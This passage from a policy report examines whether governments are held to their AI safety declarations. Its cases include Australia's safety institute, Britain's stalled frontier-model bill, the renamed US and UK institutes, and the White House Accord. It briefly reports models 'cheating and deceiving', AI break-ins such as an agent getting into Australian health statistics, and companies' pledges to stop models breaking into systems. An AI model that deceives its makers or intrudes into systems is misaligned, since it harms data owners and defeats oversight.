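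Supporters of the two bodies can still say that nobody asked for a vote on the resolution that created them. A vote against the Russian text does not cancel the consent a government gave in August 2025, and the European Union's members had welcomed the panel warmly in February. Some governments may have opposed the Russian text because of its sponsor or its passages on monopolies. But 57 governments have now voted against a resolution in support of the panel and the Dialogue, whereas only two opposed the panel's members in February. A government that dislikes a question at the next Dialogue can reply that UN members disagree about what the Dialogue is for.

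The split vote makes a claim of universal agreement less convincing, but it also helps critics hold governments to their votes. Critics in India and Brazil, for example, can now point out that their governments voted for the sentence on human rights rather than merely allowing it to pass.

### Proposals to add a review

Several participants in Geneva wanted the Dialogue to check whether governments and companies carry out what they agree to. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the session on safety, said that the world had enough AI principles and needed "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. She wanted countries to agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 meeting. Her co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profit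 organisations, proposed that each Dialogue measure progress against a shared baseline. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, also asked governments to implement their multilateral commitments with money and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). In September Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

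The proposals differ in how much scrutiny individual governments would face. If each Dialogue measures the world's progress against a baseline, no single government has to explain a bad result. Costa Rica's plan could eventually make countries comparable, but a common vocabulary is only an early step toward a review. Independent oversight would expose governments to the most scrutiny, and it is also what the American government most opposes.

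Objections also come from outside Washington. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told the Geneva meeting that the Dialogue was "not a top-down platform" and that the multilateral model of the 1950s did not suit AI. He wanted countries to learn from one another and connect their different rules. Poorer governments could also complain about the burden. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, Bogantes said, and a review of frontier safety would take up officials' time in countries that have no frontier models. The UN could easily address this objection by starting with the few states where companies build such models, although these are also the states best able to refuse.

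If the panel judged governments, it might lose the independence that makes its findings useful. Ukraine's complaint about one expert shows how quickly delegates look for national bias even when members only summarise research. A separate group of officials or evaluators would be better placed to judge them, as in the Universal Periodic Review, where governments do the questioning.

Any of these changes would need the consent of the governments under review. Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still set the agenda and decide how they carry out non-binding commitments, even though companies and campaigners take part in AI diplomacy. A majority in the Assembly could add a review over American objections, as it did when it appointed the panel, but it could not make the United States attend.

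A voluntary report might be easier to obtain. Nearly all governments have presented at least one review of their own progress on the UN's development goals, though the United States is among the few that have not. Governments tend to flatter themselves in these reviews, but they still make claims that opposition politicians and journalists at home can check, which is more than the Dialogue has produced so far. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue can propose a similar report when they consult governments on priorities, which the Assembly has told them to do before it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

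## Has any government been held to its words?

No UN body asks a government what it has done about an AI declaration, so critics have to ask at home, in parliaments, newspapers and election campaigns. Critics in Australia asked for more than a year before the government founded the AI safety institute they wanted. British critics could quote a firmer promise, but it came from a party manifesto rather than a summit, and the government has not kept it. Hardly anyone seems to have quoted the Seoul ministers' plan to propose risk thresholds. The table applies the four conditions for entrapment to these three cases and to the declarations of autumn 2026.

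| Case | Did critics quote the promise? | Did the government answer within its terms? | Did it take a costly step? | Does the promise explain the step best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's safety institute | Yes | Yes, after a long silence | A small one | Not shown |
| Britain's rules for powerful models | The manifesto yes, Bletchley hardly | Partly | No | No step to explain |
| Seoul risk thresholds | No known case | No | No | No step to explain |
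| Autumn 2026 declarations | Only as precedents | No | No | No, the break-ins explain them better |

### Australia and its safety institute

Most of the governments that built AI safety institutes early had decided to do so before the Seoul Declaration, so nobody could have used it to push them. Britain and the United States announced theirs in the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Japan launched one in February 2024, and Canada promised money for one that April. France followed in January 2025, but it had its own reason to hurry because it was about to host the next summit. If an AI declaration has trapped any government, it is probably Australia's. Australia signed at Seoul in May 2024, went another year and a half without an institute, and announced one after facing public criticism for the delay.

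Australia had promised less than its critics claimed. At Bletchley, it joined the other participants in supporting a research network. In the Seoul declaration, reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions. In the annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they only commended such work. A government with no institute and no plan for one could agree to both sentences without contradicting itself.

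In its announcement about the summit, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) said only that Australia would join a network of safety institutes and that the department would coordinate its participation. Australia kept that promise. Its officials met the other members in Vancouver in July 2025 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), although Australia had no safety institute.

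Campaigners read the declaration more ambitiously. In August 2024, after a Senate committee heard evidence on the subject, a coalition of experts complained in Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024) that the participants at Seoul had "committed to" create or expand institutes. They also complained that Ed Husic, the industry minister, had not explained what Australia would do. The campaigners took "create or expand" from the declaration but added "committed" themselves. At the hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, worried that Husic was setting up temporary expert groups instead of a lasting institute. When told what Britain and Canada spent on theirs, Pocock said, "That seems very doable to me". A Microsoft executive also wanted Australia to take part in the network.

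The committee finished its report in November 2024. Pocock recommended an institute, but neither major party took a definite position, according to a campaign statement in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *The $600 Billion Question*. For the 2025 election, the campaigners asked the next government for an institute and an Australian AI Act with mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses, and published a scorecard of candidates' positions. In *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, their coordinator, Greg Sadler, said Australia was the only signatory that had yet to meet its obligations, and accused it of setting a "dangerous precedent" by committing to specific actions and failing to follow through. In April 2025, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* repeated the charge and warned against breaking commitments to allies such as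 Britain, South Korea and the European Union, though none of those allies is known to have complained.

The charge was exaggerated. Germany and Italy had also signed but had not founded national institutes, though the European Union's AI Office did similar work on their behalf. Ministers could also have replied that they had only supported other participants' efforts, or that Australia's existing National AI Centre was one of the "other relevant institutions" in the text, but they do not appear to have made either argument.

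On 25 November 2025 ministers accepted the campaigners' reading instead. The new industry minister, Tim Ayres (2025), in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, called the institute a commitment that Australia had signed up to at Seoul. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister beside him, told reporters that the government had committed there to establish an institute and was now "delivering on that commitment". Ayres repeated the claim on the radio in *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*.

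Their officials were more careful. In a briefing cleared the day before the announcement, they wrote that it would reaffirm Australia's commitment "to collaborate with international partners" under the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later released the briefing as part of *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre at a Sydney university, read the 2024 promise as one to join the network. The department describes Seoul even more vaguely on its web page *AI safety science*, as a commitment to advance the science.

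So the ministers chose the strongest reading available, but they did so on the day they could claim to have satisfied it, and politicians like to announce that they have kept a promise. If Husic had accepted the same reading in August 2024, when the government could not yet claim to have satisfied it, that would have been much better evidence that the government felt bound.

The institute cost the government a modest amount of money, A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, or about A$7.5 million a year, with A$7.9 million of continuing funding from 2029–30. Britain had started its own with £100 million. The Australian institute is a branch of the department, with teams that track risks, test models, and advise agencies and regulators. Officials wrote in February 2026 that it was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. At a Senate hearing that June, Pocock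 asked why it was getting so little compared with its British and Canadian counterparts, as AAP's *AI on a budget* reported, and Ayres insisted that it would have comparable features. The government did not have to fight industry over the institute either. The Business Council of Australia supported the idea, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025).

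An AI Act would have been a larger concession. In the radio interview, Sabra Lane reminded Ayres that Husic had consulted industry for a year and had said in January 2025 that the government was in the final stages of developing mandatory guidelines. Ayres answered that he was building on Husic's work. A week later the government published its National AI Plan without legislated guardrails. Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed* quotes the Greens senator David Shoebridge calling the institute a "toothless tiger".

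The campaigners had thus won the demand that was easier to meet, which was also the only one they could connect to Seoul. In the spiral model, a tactical concession looks like this at first. The institute may later strengthen the case for a law if its staff find dangers that ministers cannot ignore. *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Charlton was describing the institute as a "national testing capability" and warning that powerful models were already cheating and deceiving. But ministers can also answer demands for legislation by pointing to the institute. In Tingley and Tomz's experiment, a modest climate pledge similarly made Americans more willing to settle for a modest cut. Officials were already calling the institute a key element of Australia's regulatory approach in the November briefing.

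There are several other explanations for the decision. China created a safety institute without signing at Seoul, so governments were building these institutes whether or not they had endorsed that text. Campaigners had hoped for a hung parliament that would give independents such as Pocock more influence, but Labor won a large majority in May 2025 and did not need the independents. Ayres had promised a national AI plan by the end of the year, and since it would contain no new mandatory rules, he probably needed something else to include on safety. The government was also in no hurry to satisfy the Senate, and tabled its response to the committee on 1 April 2026, more than sixteen months after the final report (Australian Government, 2026).

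The Albanese government also does not seem especially embarrassed by broken promises. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reports that the government announced and funded a permanent AI advisory body in the 2024–25 budget, then confirmed in December 2025 that it would not set one up. It had made that promise to its own voters, and the promise was more definite than anything in the Seoul Declaration.

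The campaigners can fairly answer that the government could have met its political needs by giving the National AI Centre more money. Instead, it founded the kind of institute they had demanded, and both ministers justified it with the argument the campaigners had been making for fifteen months. The Seoul text and the campaign therefore probably influenced the institute's form and may have hastened its creation. But a trapped government would have run out of acceptable excuses, and this one still had good excuses that it never tried. The department withheld parts of the briefings because they concerned cabinet business or internal deliberation. Cabinet records for 2025 would normally stay closed until 2046, so the public may not learn before then whether anyone mentioned Seoul when the decision was discussed.

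### Britain's promised rules for powerful models

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In that month's King's Speech, the new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Ministers then said they would consult before introducing a bill. A year later, *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*, by the British charity Glitch, described the bill as "non-moving".

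Critics can accuse the government of breaking a promise to British voters, but at Bletchley it had agreed only to build risk-based policies, which might or might not include a law. Even if Labour had passed the bill, it would have been hard to attribute it to Bletchley.

In Parliament, ministers have mostly cited Bletchley as an achievement. A week after the summit, a government statement listed a shared ambition to invest in public sector AI capability among the results (Parallel Parliament, 2023). In May 2024 a minister reminded the Commons that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed at Bletchley that AI should be safe and human-centric (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*). Peter Kyle, then in opposition, did use the declaration to attack the government in 2023, when he demanded binding rules. As technology secretary from July 2024 to September 2025, he did not introduce the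 bill either.

In July 2025 an MP asked what ministers were doing to make companies honour the commitments they had signed at the Seoul summit (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was talking to the major developers. She did not say what would happen to a company that broke its commitments. The MP had not asked about the promises that governments had made at the same summit, so Clark did not have to defend them.

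Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened its inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, in July 2025. Expert witnesses told the committee that the government's approach would not protect people's rights, Computer Weekly reported in *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. When participants brought up Britain's international promises, they turned to the Council of Europe. The committee planned to ask legal experts at one session about the principles Britain had signed up to there. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), a submission from a European civil society group, urged the government to speed up ratification, evidently of the Council's AI treaty, which Britain signed in September 2024. Human rights lawyers have good reason to prefer a human rights treaty to a declaration about frontier models, but their choice does suggest that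 the Bletchley Declaration is of little use to critics who have anything firmer to cite.

Pressure for legislation has continued. On 4 June 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond opened a Lords debate on the case for an AI bill covering all sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 14 September the Joint Committee called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator because it considered the risks to human rights severe. The committee's proposal goes well beyond Labour's promise, which concerned a handful of companies.

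Andy Burnham's government had listed no bill on frontier models in its update on AI a week earlier. Because he is pursuing a global agreement through the G20, he can tell anyone who quotes the manifesto that the problem needs an international solution. That answer is respectable but incomplete, since Britain could regulate the companies that operate there while it negotiates. Burnham also made it harder to argue that the danger is too uncertain to legislate about when he read the AI Security Institute's warning to Parliament in November. He has faced no visible consequences for the delay so far.

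### The thresholds due before Paris

The Seoul ministers planned to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025. The British government described this plan in bolder language than the ministers had used. Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The Independent reported that the countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold. Critics could therefore have quoted the government's publicity as well as the ministers' more cautious text.

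The Paris summit's statement contained no thresholds, and there is no public sign that the ministers had circulated joint proposals beforehand. The OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI in the summer of 2024, and several companies published their own thresholds, as they had separately promised at Seoul. Neither was a proposal from the 27 governments and the European Union, though a generous reader might count both as progress.

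The ministers also looked forward to the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety by the same deadline, the Paris summit, and it came out in time. In a 2025 letter to the chair of a Commons committee, the British technology department, DSIT, wrote that the report delivered on the mandate of the countries at Bletchley. This promise was easy to keep, and nobody had to embarrass governments into keeping it. Britain had commissioned the report and the AI Safety Institute had hosted its secretariat, so one government was clearly responsible for it. The scientists could also finish it without any government having to accept a limit on anything. To agree on thresholds, governments would have had to say when a model was too dangerous without safeguards, and companies would immediately have asked what followed from that.

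Many people complained that the Paris summit had neglected safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity. Complaints that the ministers had missed their own deadline are much harder to find, as are explanations from any government. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines had good reason to notice, because they too want governments to agree on limits for dangerous models. But they cite the companies' promise from Seoul and not the ministers'. They suggested that governments use the New Delhi summit of February 2026 to turn the companies' pledges into shared risk thresholds. They could have added that governments were already late, since the Seoul ministers had planned to have proposals for such thresholds ready a year before that summit.

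The most likely reason for this silence is that the plan was obscure. It is in the closing section of the third Seoul document, and the companies' commitments had attracted more attention. The governments that hosted and shaped the Seoul summit had also changed. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and the Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit. This case cannot show whether entrapment works on frontier AI, because no one is known to have tried it.

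Systematic scoring might have exposed the missing proposals. Researchers at the University of Toronto check every year whether G7 and G20 members have kept selected summit promises, and give each government 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. No comparable series seems to exist for the AI safety declarations. One would help critics know what to ask about. Britain, for example, would get a 1 for the scientific report, but the score would show only that it acted, not whether anyone had to shame it into acting.

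### Break-ins and declarations in autumn 2026

Leaders might have endorsed the texts of autumn 2026 because their earlier promises made it awkward to refuse, or because the summer's events frightened them. The timing fits the second explanation better, since Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face became public.

The list of signatories supports the same conclusion. Finland and Norway, which started the appeal, had not been at Bletchley and did not sign the two main Seoul texts, so critics could not have used the Bletchley or Seoul texts against them. Britain and France, which had endorsed Bletchley and both Seoul texts, did not endorse the appeal. Ten of the 28 Bletchley countries (36 percent) endorsed the Call for Control, compared with ten of the roughly 165 other UN members (6 percent). But the British hosts had invited countries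 that already cared about AI or mattered to it, and such countries would have been more likely to sign in 2026 even without the summit.

At least thirteen of the twenty governments that endorsed the September appeal were missing from the Dutch list for the 2026 Paris Call seven weeks later, in November, although the two texts have similar aims. The list named nine governments, at most seven of which had endorsed the appeal. The missing governments may have needed more time. If they had felt trapped by their own words, one would expect some sign of discomfort, such as a public excuse for not signing.

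The break-ins cannot explain everything, because some officials were worried before the news came out. Charlton warned about models that deceive their makers in the week of 14 July, and the attack on Hugging Face became public on 16 July. The break-ins also don't explain why leaders made the particular demands they did. Those demands were already in circulation, and earlier declarations had probably helped make them familiar to diplomats, which is a real contribution but an example of ideas spreading rather than of entrapment.

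### The Red Lines deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was the most organised attempt to move governments beyond declarations. Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). By July 2026 the organisers counted over 300 people and 90 organisations. They asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. They do not insist on a particular list, but their examples include letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

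The organisers ask governments to build on promises they have already made. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The Council of Europe has a treaty on AI, and European Union law prohibits some uses of it. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The organisers mention the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits only as signs that governments see the need to cooperate.

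The organisers use these promises to show that agreement is possible, not to accuse anyone of breaking one. A critic could embarrass governments with the UNESCO recommendation, because several states that adopted it run large surveillance systems. The organisers had a sensible reason not to do this, since they were trying to bring diplomats together and the prospect of public criticism might have kept some away. They report having engaged diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. But this approach also meant that no government had to answer for its record.

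They proposed a series of steps towards an agreement, most of which governments and the UN have now had the chance to take.

| Proposed step | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel publishes a brief on red lines | None given | The panel published a brief on AI agents in September 2026 |
| Governments endorse the first red lines in New Delhi | February 2026 | They endorsed a text that does not contain the word "safety" |
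| The Geneva Dialogue summarises a set of red lines | July 2026 | The co-chairs' four points of agreement include no prohibition |
| A General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement opens the way to treaty talks | End of 2026 | None of the autumn declarations does so |

The last step, a statement launching negotiations, is much smaller than the campaign's public demand for an agreement that is operational and enforced by the end of the year. Governments have not issued even that statement. The Call for Control comes closest, with its request that UN members explore a new institution.

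The organisers describe their progress more favourably. They say that their workshops independently identified the same six areas of unacceptable risk, which would be useful groundwork for a treaty. Some of their other evidence is poor. They list support for binding international guardrails from Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis among the developments since the launch, but Vance had attacked foreign regulation in Paris, and Francis had died five months before the campaign began.

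When the end-of-2026 deadline passes, critics will be able to call governments slow but not accuse them of breaking a promise, because campaigners set that date and none of the declarations adopted it. The closest thing to a new red line this autumn was Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. It resembles the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, which the campaigners had cited as a precedent. But Bessent presented the new promise as a result of talks between the two presidents, and there is no public evidence that anyone had quoted the 2024 understanding to either of them.

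## How governments have loosened the hold of what they signed

Critics have rarely quoted the AI declarations, so few governments have had to defend themselves. Several governments have nevertheless made the declarations harder to use against them by changing the summits' theme, the safety institutes' names or who is responsible for safety.

Jennifer Dixon's *Rhetorical adaptation and resistance to international norms* explains how a government can resist a norm by drawing on its content instead of rejecting it. It can disregard the norm, avoid it, reinterpret it or signal support for it. Dixon traces Turkey's official account of the Armenian Genocide over six decades. Turkish officials have argued, for example, that the killings do not meet the legal definition of genocide. In doing so, they accept the ban on genocide and dispute only whether it applies.

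Governments can also resist a rule through their actions, by evading it. *Evading international law* (Búzás, 2017) defines evasion as deliberately keeping to the letter of a rule while violating its purpose. For instance, officials who are barred from segregating schools by race can sort children by a test that one group usually fails. Búzás calls evasion a false positive because it looks like compliance, and he warns that its legality can hinder accountability. *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?* (Búzás, 2018) traces the problem to how imperfectly states turn norms into law. Phrases such as "as appropriate" leave such a wide gap between the letter and purpose of the AI declarations that governments can evade them with little effort.

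### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

Each host gave the AI summit a new title and a wider programme, and the wording on danger became weaker after Seoul.

| Summit | Main themes of the programme | Wording on danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, 2023 | Misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, effects on society | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | "Severe risks", with two kinds described |
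| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | "Safe" is one of seven adjectives for good AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | Seven working groups, one of them on "Safe and Trusted AI" | "Secure and trusted" AI, with no mention of safety |

In New Delhi even the working group's title did not survive, since governments replaced "safe" with "secure" in the text they endorsed.

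Courtney Fung describes a similar process in *Rhetorical adaptation, normative resistance and international order-making* (2020), a study of China and the responsibility to protect. Under that doctrine, states must protect people from mass atrocities, and other countries may step in if they fail. China attached older ideas about sovereignty to the doctrine rather than simply opposing it. Fung argues that a government can change a norm's content this way and attract less criticism for obstruction. The summit hosts had a comparable advantage, because anyone who objected to a session on jobs or on poor countries' access to computing power would have seemed not to care about the issue.

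France and India had other reasons to widen the agenda, and neither had faced much criticism over Bletchley. There is no sign that either did it to avoid a promise. But the change helped other governments avoid one. Ministers had planned at Seoul to propose risk thresholds, and the summit they then attended had no time set aside to ask for those proposals.

The hosts faced few consequences for this. Safety researchers and some company heads complained about the AI Action Summit in Paris, but India attracted more signatories than any earlier host, and they included the United States and China. The new theme didn't last, however. Twenty-one months after the Paris summit, and a few months after the break-ins, France was collecting signatures for a text with "safety and security" in its title.

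### Safety institutes without the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also announced a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and that was largely true for the most advanced models, which it continued to test for dangerous capabilities. The warning it gave Andy Burnham in November 2026 was one it could have given under its old name.

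Critics could point to one inconsistency with the Bletchley Declaration, in which Britain had agreed that "bias mitigation" needed to be addressed, in the same sentence as safety and human oversight. When the government removed bias from the AI Security Institute's work, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, objected. The objection did the government no visible harm. Britain had never promised that the AI Security Institute would deal with bias, and regulators could still do so.

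The American changes went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and said that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, under voluntary agreements with companies. Its new tasks included assessing foreign models and resisting foreign rules that Washington considered burdensome to American companies. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

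By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Its director lost his job in April within days of starting, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently begun having staff report to it informally. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

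Despite this weakness, CAISI still had a role in the administration's plans for testing models before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee had also advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law. The larger change was in what outsiders could learn. At Seoul, the Biden administration had supported safety institutes and a shared science of AI safety. Keeping an institute open satisfies the first part of that promise, but the institute contributes little to the shared science if it publishes nothing.

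That looks like evasion, but evasion requires intent, and resignations or military secrecy may explain the silence just as well as bad faith. The Trump administration has also shown little interest in appearing to keep the Seoul promise, so it had less reason to hide a breach.

The American government seems to have lost some influence. In November 2024 it chaired the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes, in San Francisco. By the end of 2025 Britain was coordinating the network. But countries that want to compare test results still need American cooperation, because most of the leading companies are American.

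### Promises made by the previous government

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, the strongest American measure from the week of the Bletchley summit. He did not formally withdraw from the Bletchley or Seoul texts, and did not need to, because a president can ignore a predecessor's political declaration without telling anyone. A treaty binds a state whoever governs it, so when he left the Paris climate agreement he had to notify the United Nations and wait a year.

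Trump also had little reason to feel embarrassed about revoking Biden's order. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it, so he was keeping his word to his supporters. Reminding him that Biden had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration would only have helped him show how much had changed.

Successors sometimes inherit a promise. Mikhail Gorbachev inherited the Helsinki text that Leonid Brezhnev had signed, and several European governments changed hands while the promise to the East remained. In January 2025, Kyle wrote that Britain should lead on the opportunities of AI "as we have done on AI safety", in a passage that Ritchie and colleagues quote. His "we" included a Conservative government that he had opposed. A new government is easier to hold to an old promise if it claims the credit, or if the audience that heard the promise still matters to it. Labour met the first condition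 and Gorbachev, who needed Western goodwill, met the second, but Trump met neither on AI safety.

Critics might do better to quote Trump's first administration, which supported the OECD's principles on AI in May 2019. The principles call for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology official, spoke in favour of them in Paris. He is now the science adviser who warned the Security Council against global governance. He could not attribute the principles to Biden, but they are too general to show that he has contradicted himself.

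Trump returned to pre-release testing, though apparently not because of any earlier promise. On 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order, separate from that month's restrictions on Anthropic's models. Under the order, developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a sharp change of policy. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* attributes the change to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and a new OpenAI model.

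Officials had reportedly considered a 90-day window, and they left participation voluntary. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that they postponed an almost identical draft in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against it. The final order also rules out using it to create compulsory licensing or approval, which National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* lists first among the order's notable features. The companies and their allies thus visibly influenced the text, while nobody appears to have invoked the Bletchley Declaration.

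### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, eight days after the launch of the Call for Control, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, prevent them from breaking into other systems, and appoint an internal team to check that these controls work. Each also agreed to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and have an independent board committee oversee these measures. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

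The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) applies that sentence to a much larger group than the six. The ministers at Seoul had also accepted a role for their governments, but Trump accepted none in the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not name a common auditor or a single method of testing. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

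The accord resembles rhetorical adaptation because the signatories kept the aim of safety and the idea of outside evaluation but left out the state's duty to require either. It may also have substituted for stronger promises. Google and Meta signed it but did not sign the Paris Call six weeks later, and they could say they had already made commitments at home. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, so the accord did not have to replace the Call. There is also no evidence that Trump designed the accord to answer Finland and Norway. Americans were already demanding action over the break-ins, and Biden had obtained similar voluntary commitments from companies in 2023.

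Critics can still use the accord. Each signatory company must have a board committee and an outside evaluator, so a journalist can ask who the committee members and evaluator are. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might eventually hold a careless developer to that standard. The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A supporter of legislation can quote that sentence to all six companies, though they can easily reply that they wrote only "may".

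Pressure for binding rules continued after the accord. Crowell & Moring note that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the accord's principles, and that several states had passed laws on transparency, incident reports or audits. The planned regular meetings between the companies could also expose them to antitrust claims, since plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

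On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Arnold & Porter explain that the legal definition stayed the same and that agencies did not have to alter older documents, so the order does not seem to release the government from earlier promises about AI. It could matter more if Congress accepts a new definition, which the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose, because a narrower one could remove some systems from existing laws.

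### The American case against global governance

The administration's defenders argue that the United States leads in AI because its government leaves companies free to innovate. In the June order, Trump said the country leads partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He had explained the postponement in May by saying he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. On this view, a mandatory international review would slow the companies that follow it and help a rival that might not.

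The second argument is about who would write the rules. The Trump administration complained in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance. Its delegate to the General Assembly raised a similar worry about the UN's scientific panel. The Biden administration had agreed at Bletchley that "common principles and codes of conduct" could be useful.

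The worry about authoritarian influence is reasonable, as North Korea's sponsorship of a resolution on AI and human rights showed. But it is a better argument against giving a UN body control over American models than against reporting incidents to allies or letting them see test results. The argument from innovation is similarly limited. It may justify light rules, but it doesn't help Australia decide how to respond when an American company's AI agent gets into Australian health statistics. The administration has partly conceded these limits by agreeing to exchange testing methods and incident reports with China, the competitor it worries about most.

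### Is open rejection a return to denial?

American officials have answered calls for global governance much as governments in the spiral model's denial phase answer foreign critics, but they have not rejected the idea that powerful models should be safe. In *The Politics of International Norms*, Anette Stimmer separates disputes over the norm that justifies an action from disputes over the action itself. The Trump administration mostly disputes the action. It accepts that companies should test dangerous models, but denies that an international body should supervise the companies or that a law should compel them to test.

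The model also gives little reason to expect a denying government to take the next step and make concessions. Katzenstein notes in *Reverse-Rhetorical Entrapment*, citing Beth Simmons, that repressive governments tend to engage with criticism because they misjudge the consequences or are offered a reward such as foreign aid. Nobody can offer the United States aid, and an administration that objects to codes of conduct has probably thought about how others might use them. The original model did allow governments to slide back, but it was not built for a powerful state that disowns its predecessor's promises after an election. Even the Bush administration had kept the ban on torture in name while redefining "torture".

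A government that openly rejects a norm protects itself from the charge of hypocrisy. Critics must argue that the government is wrong, which is harder than showing that it has contradicted itself. Open rejection can still have other drawbacks. When the United States opposed the UN's scientific panel, for instance, the General Assembly appointed the experts anyway. The United States lost some influence, but not much, because its companies build most of the models that the panel studies.

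Trump gave up part of that protection when he signed the accord. He called it "morally binding", and the signatories described its controls as critical to a safe future for everyone. If a signatory never appoints an outside evaluator and the administration does nothing, critics in Washington will be able to cite a document Trump himself signed instead of relying on Biden's words from Bletchley.

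## Do the conditions for compliance hold for frontier AI?

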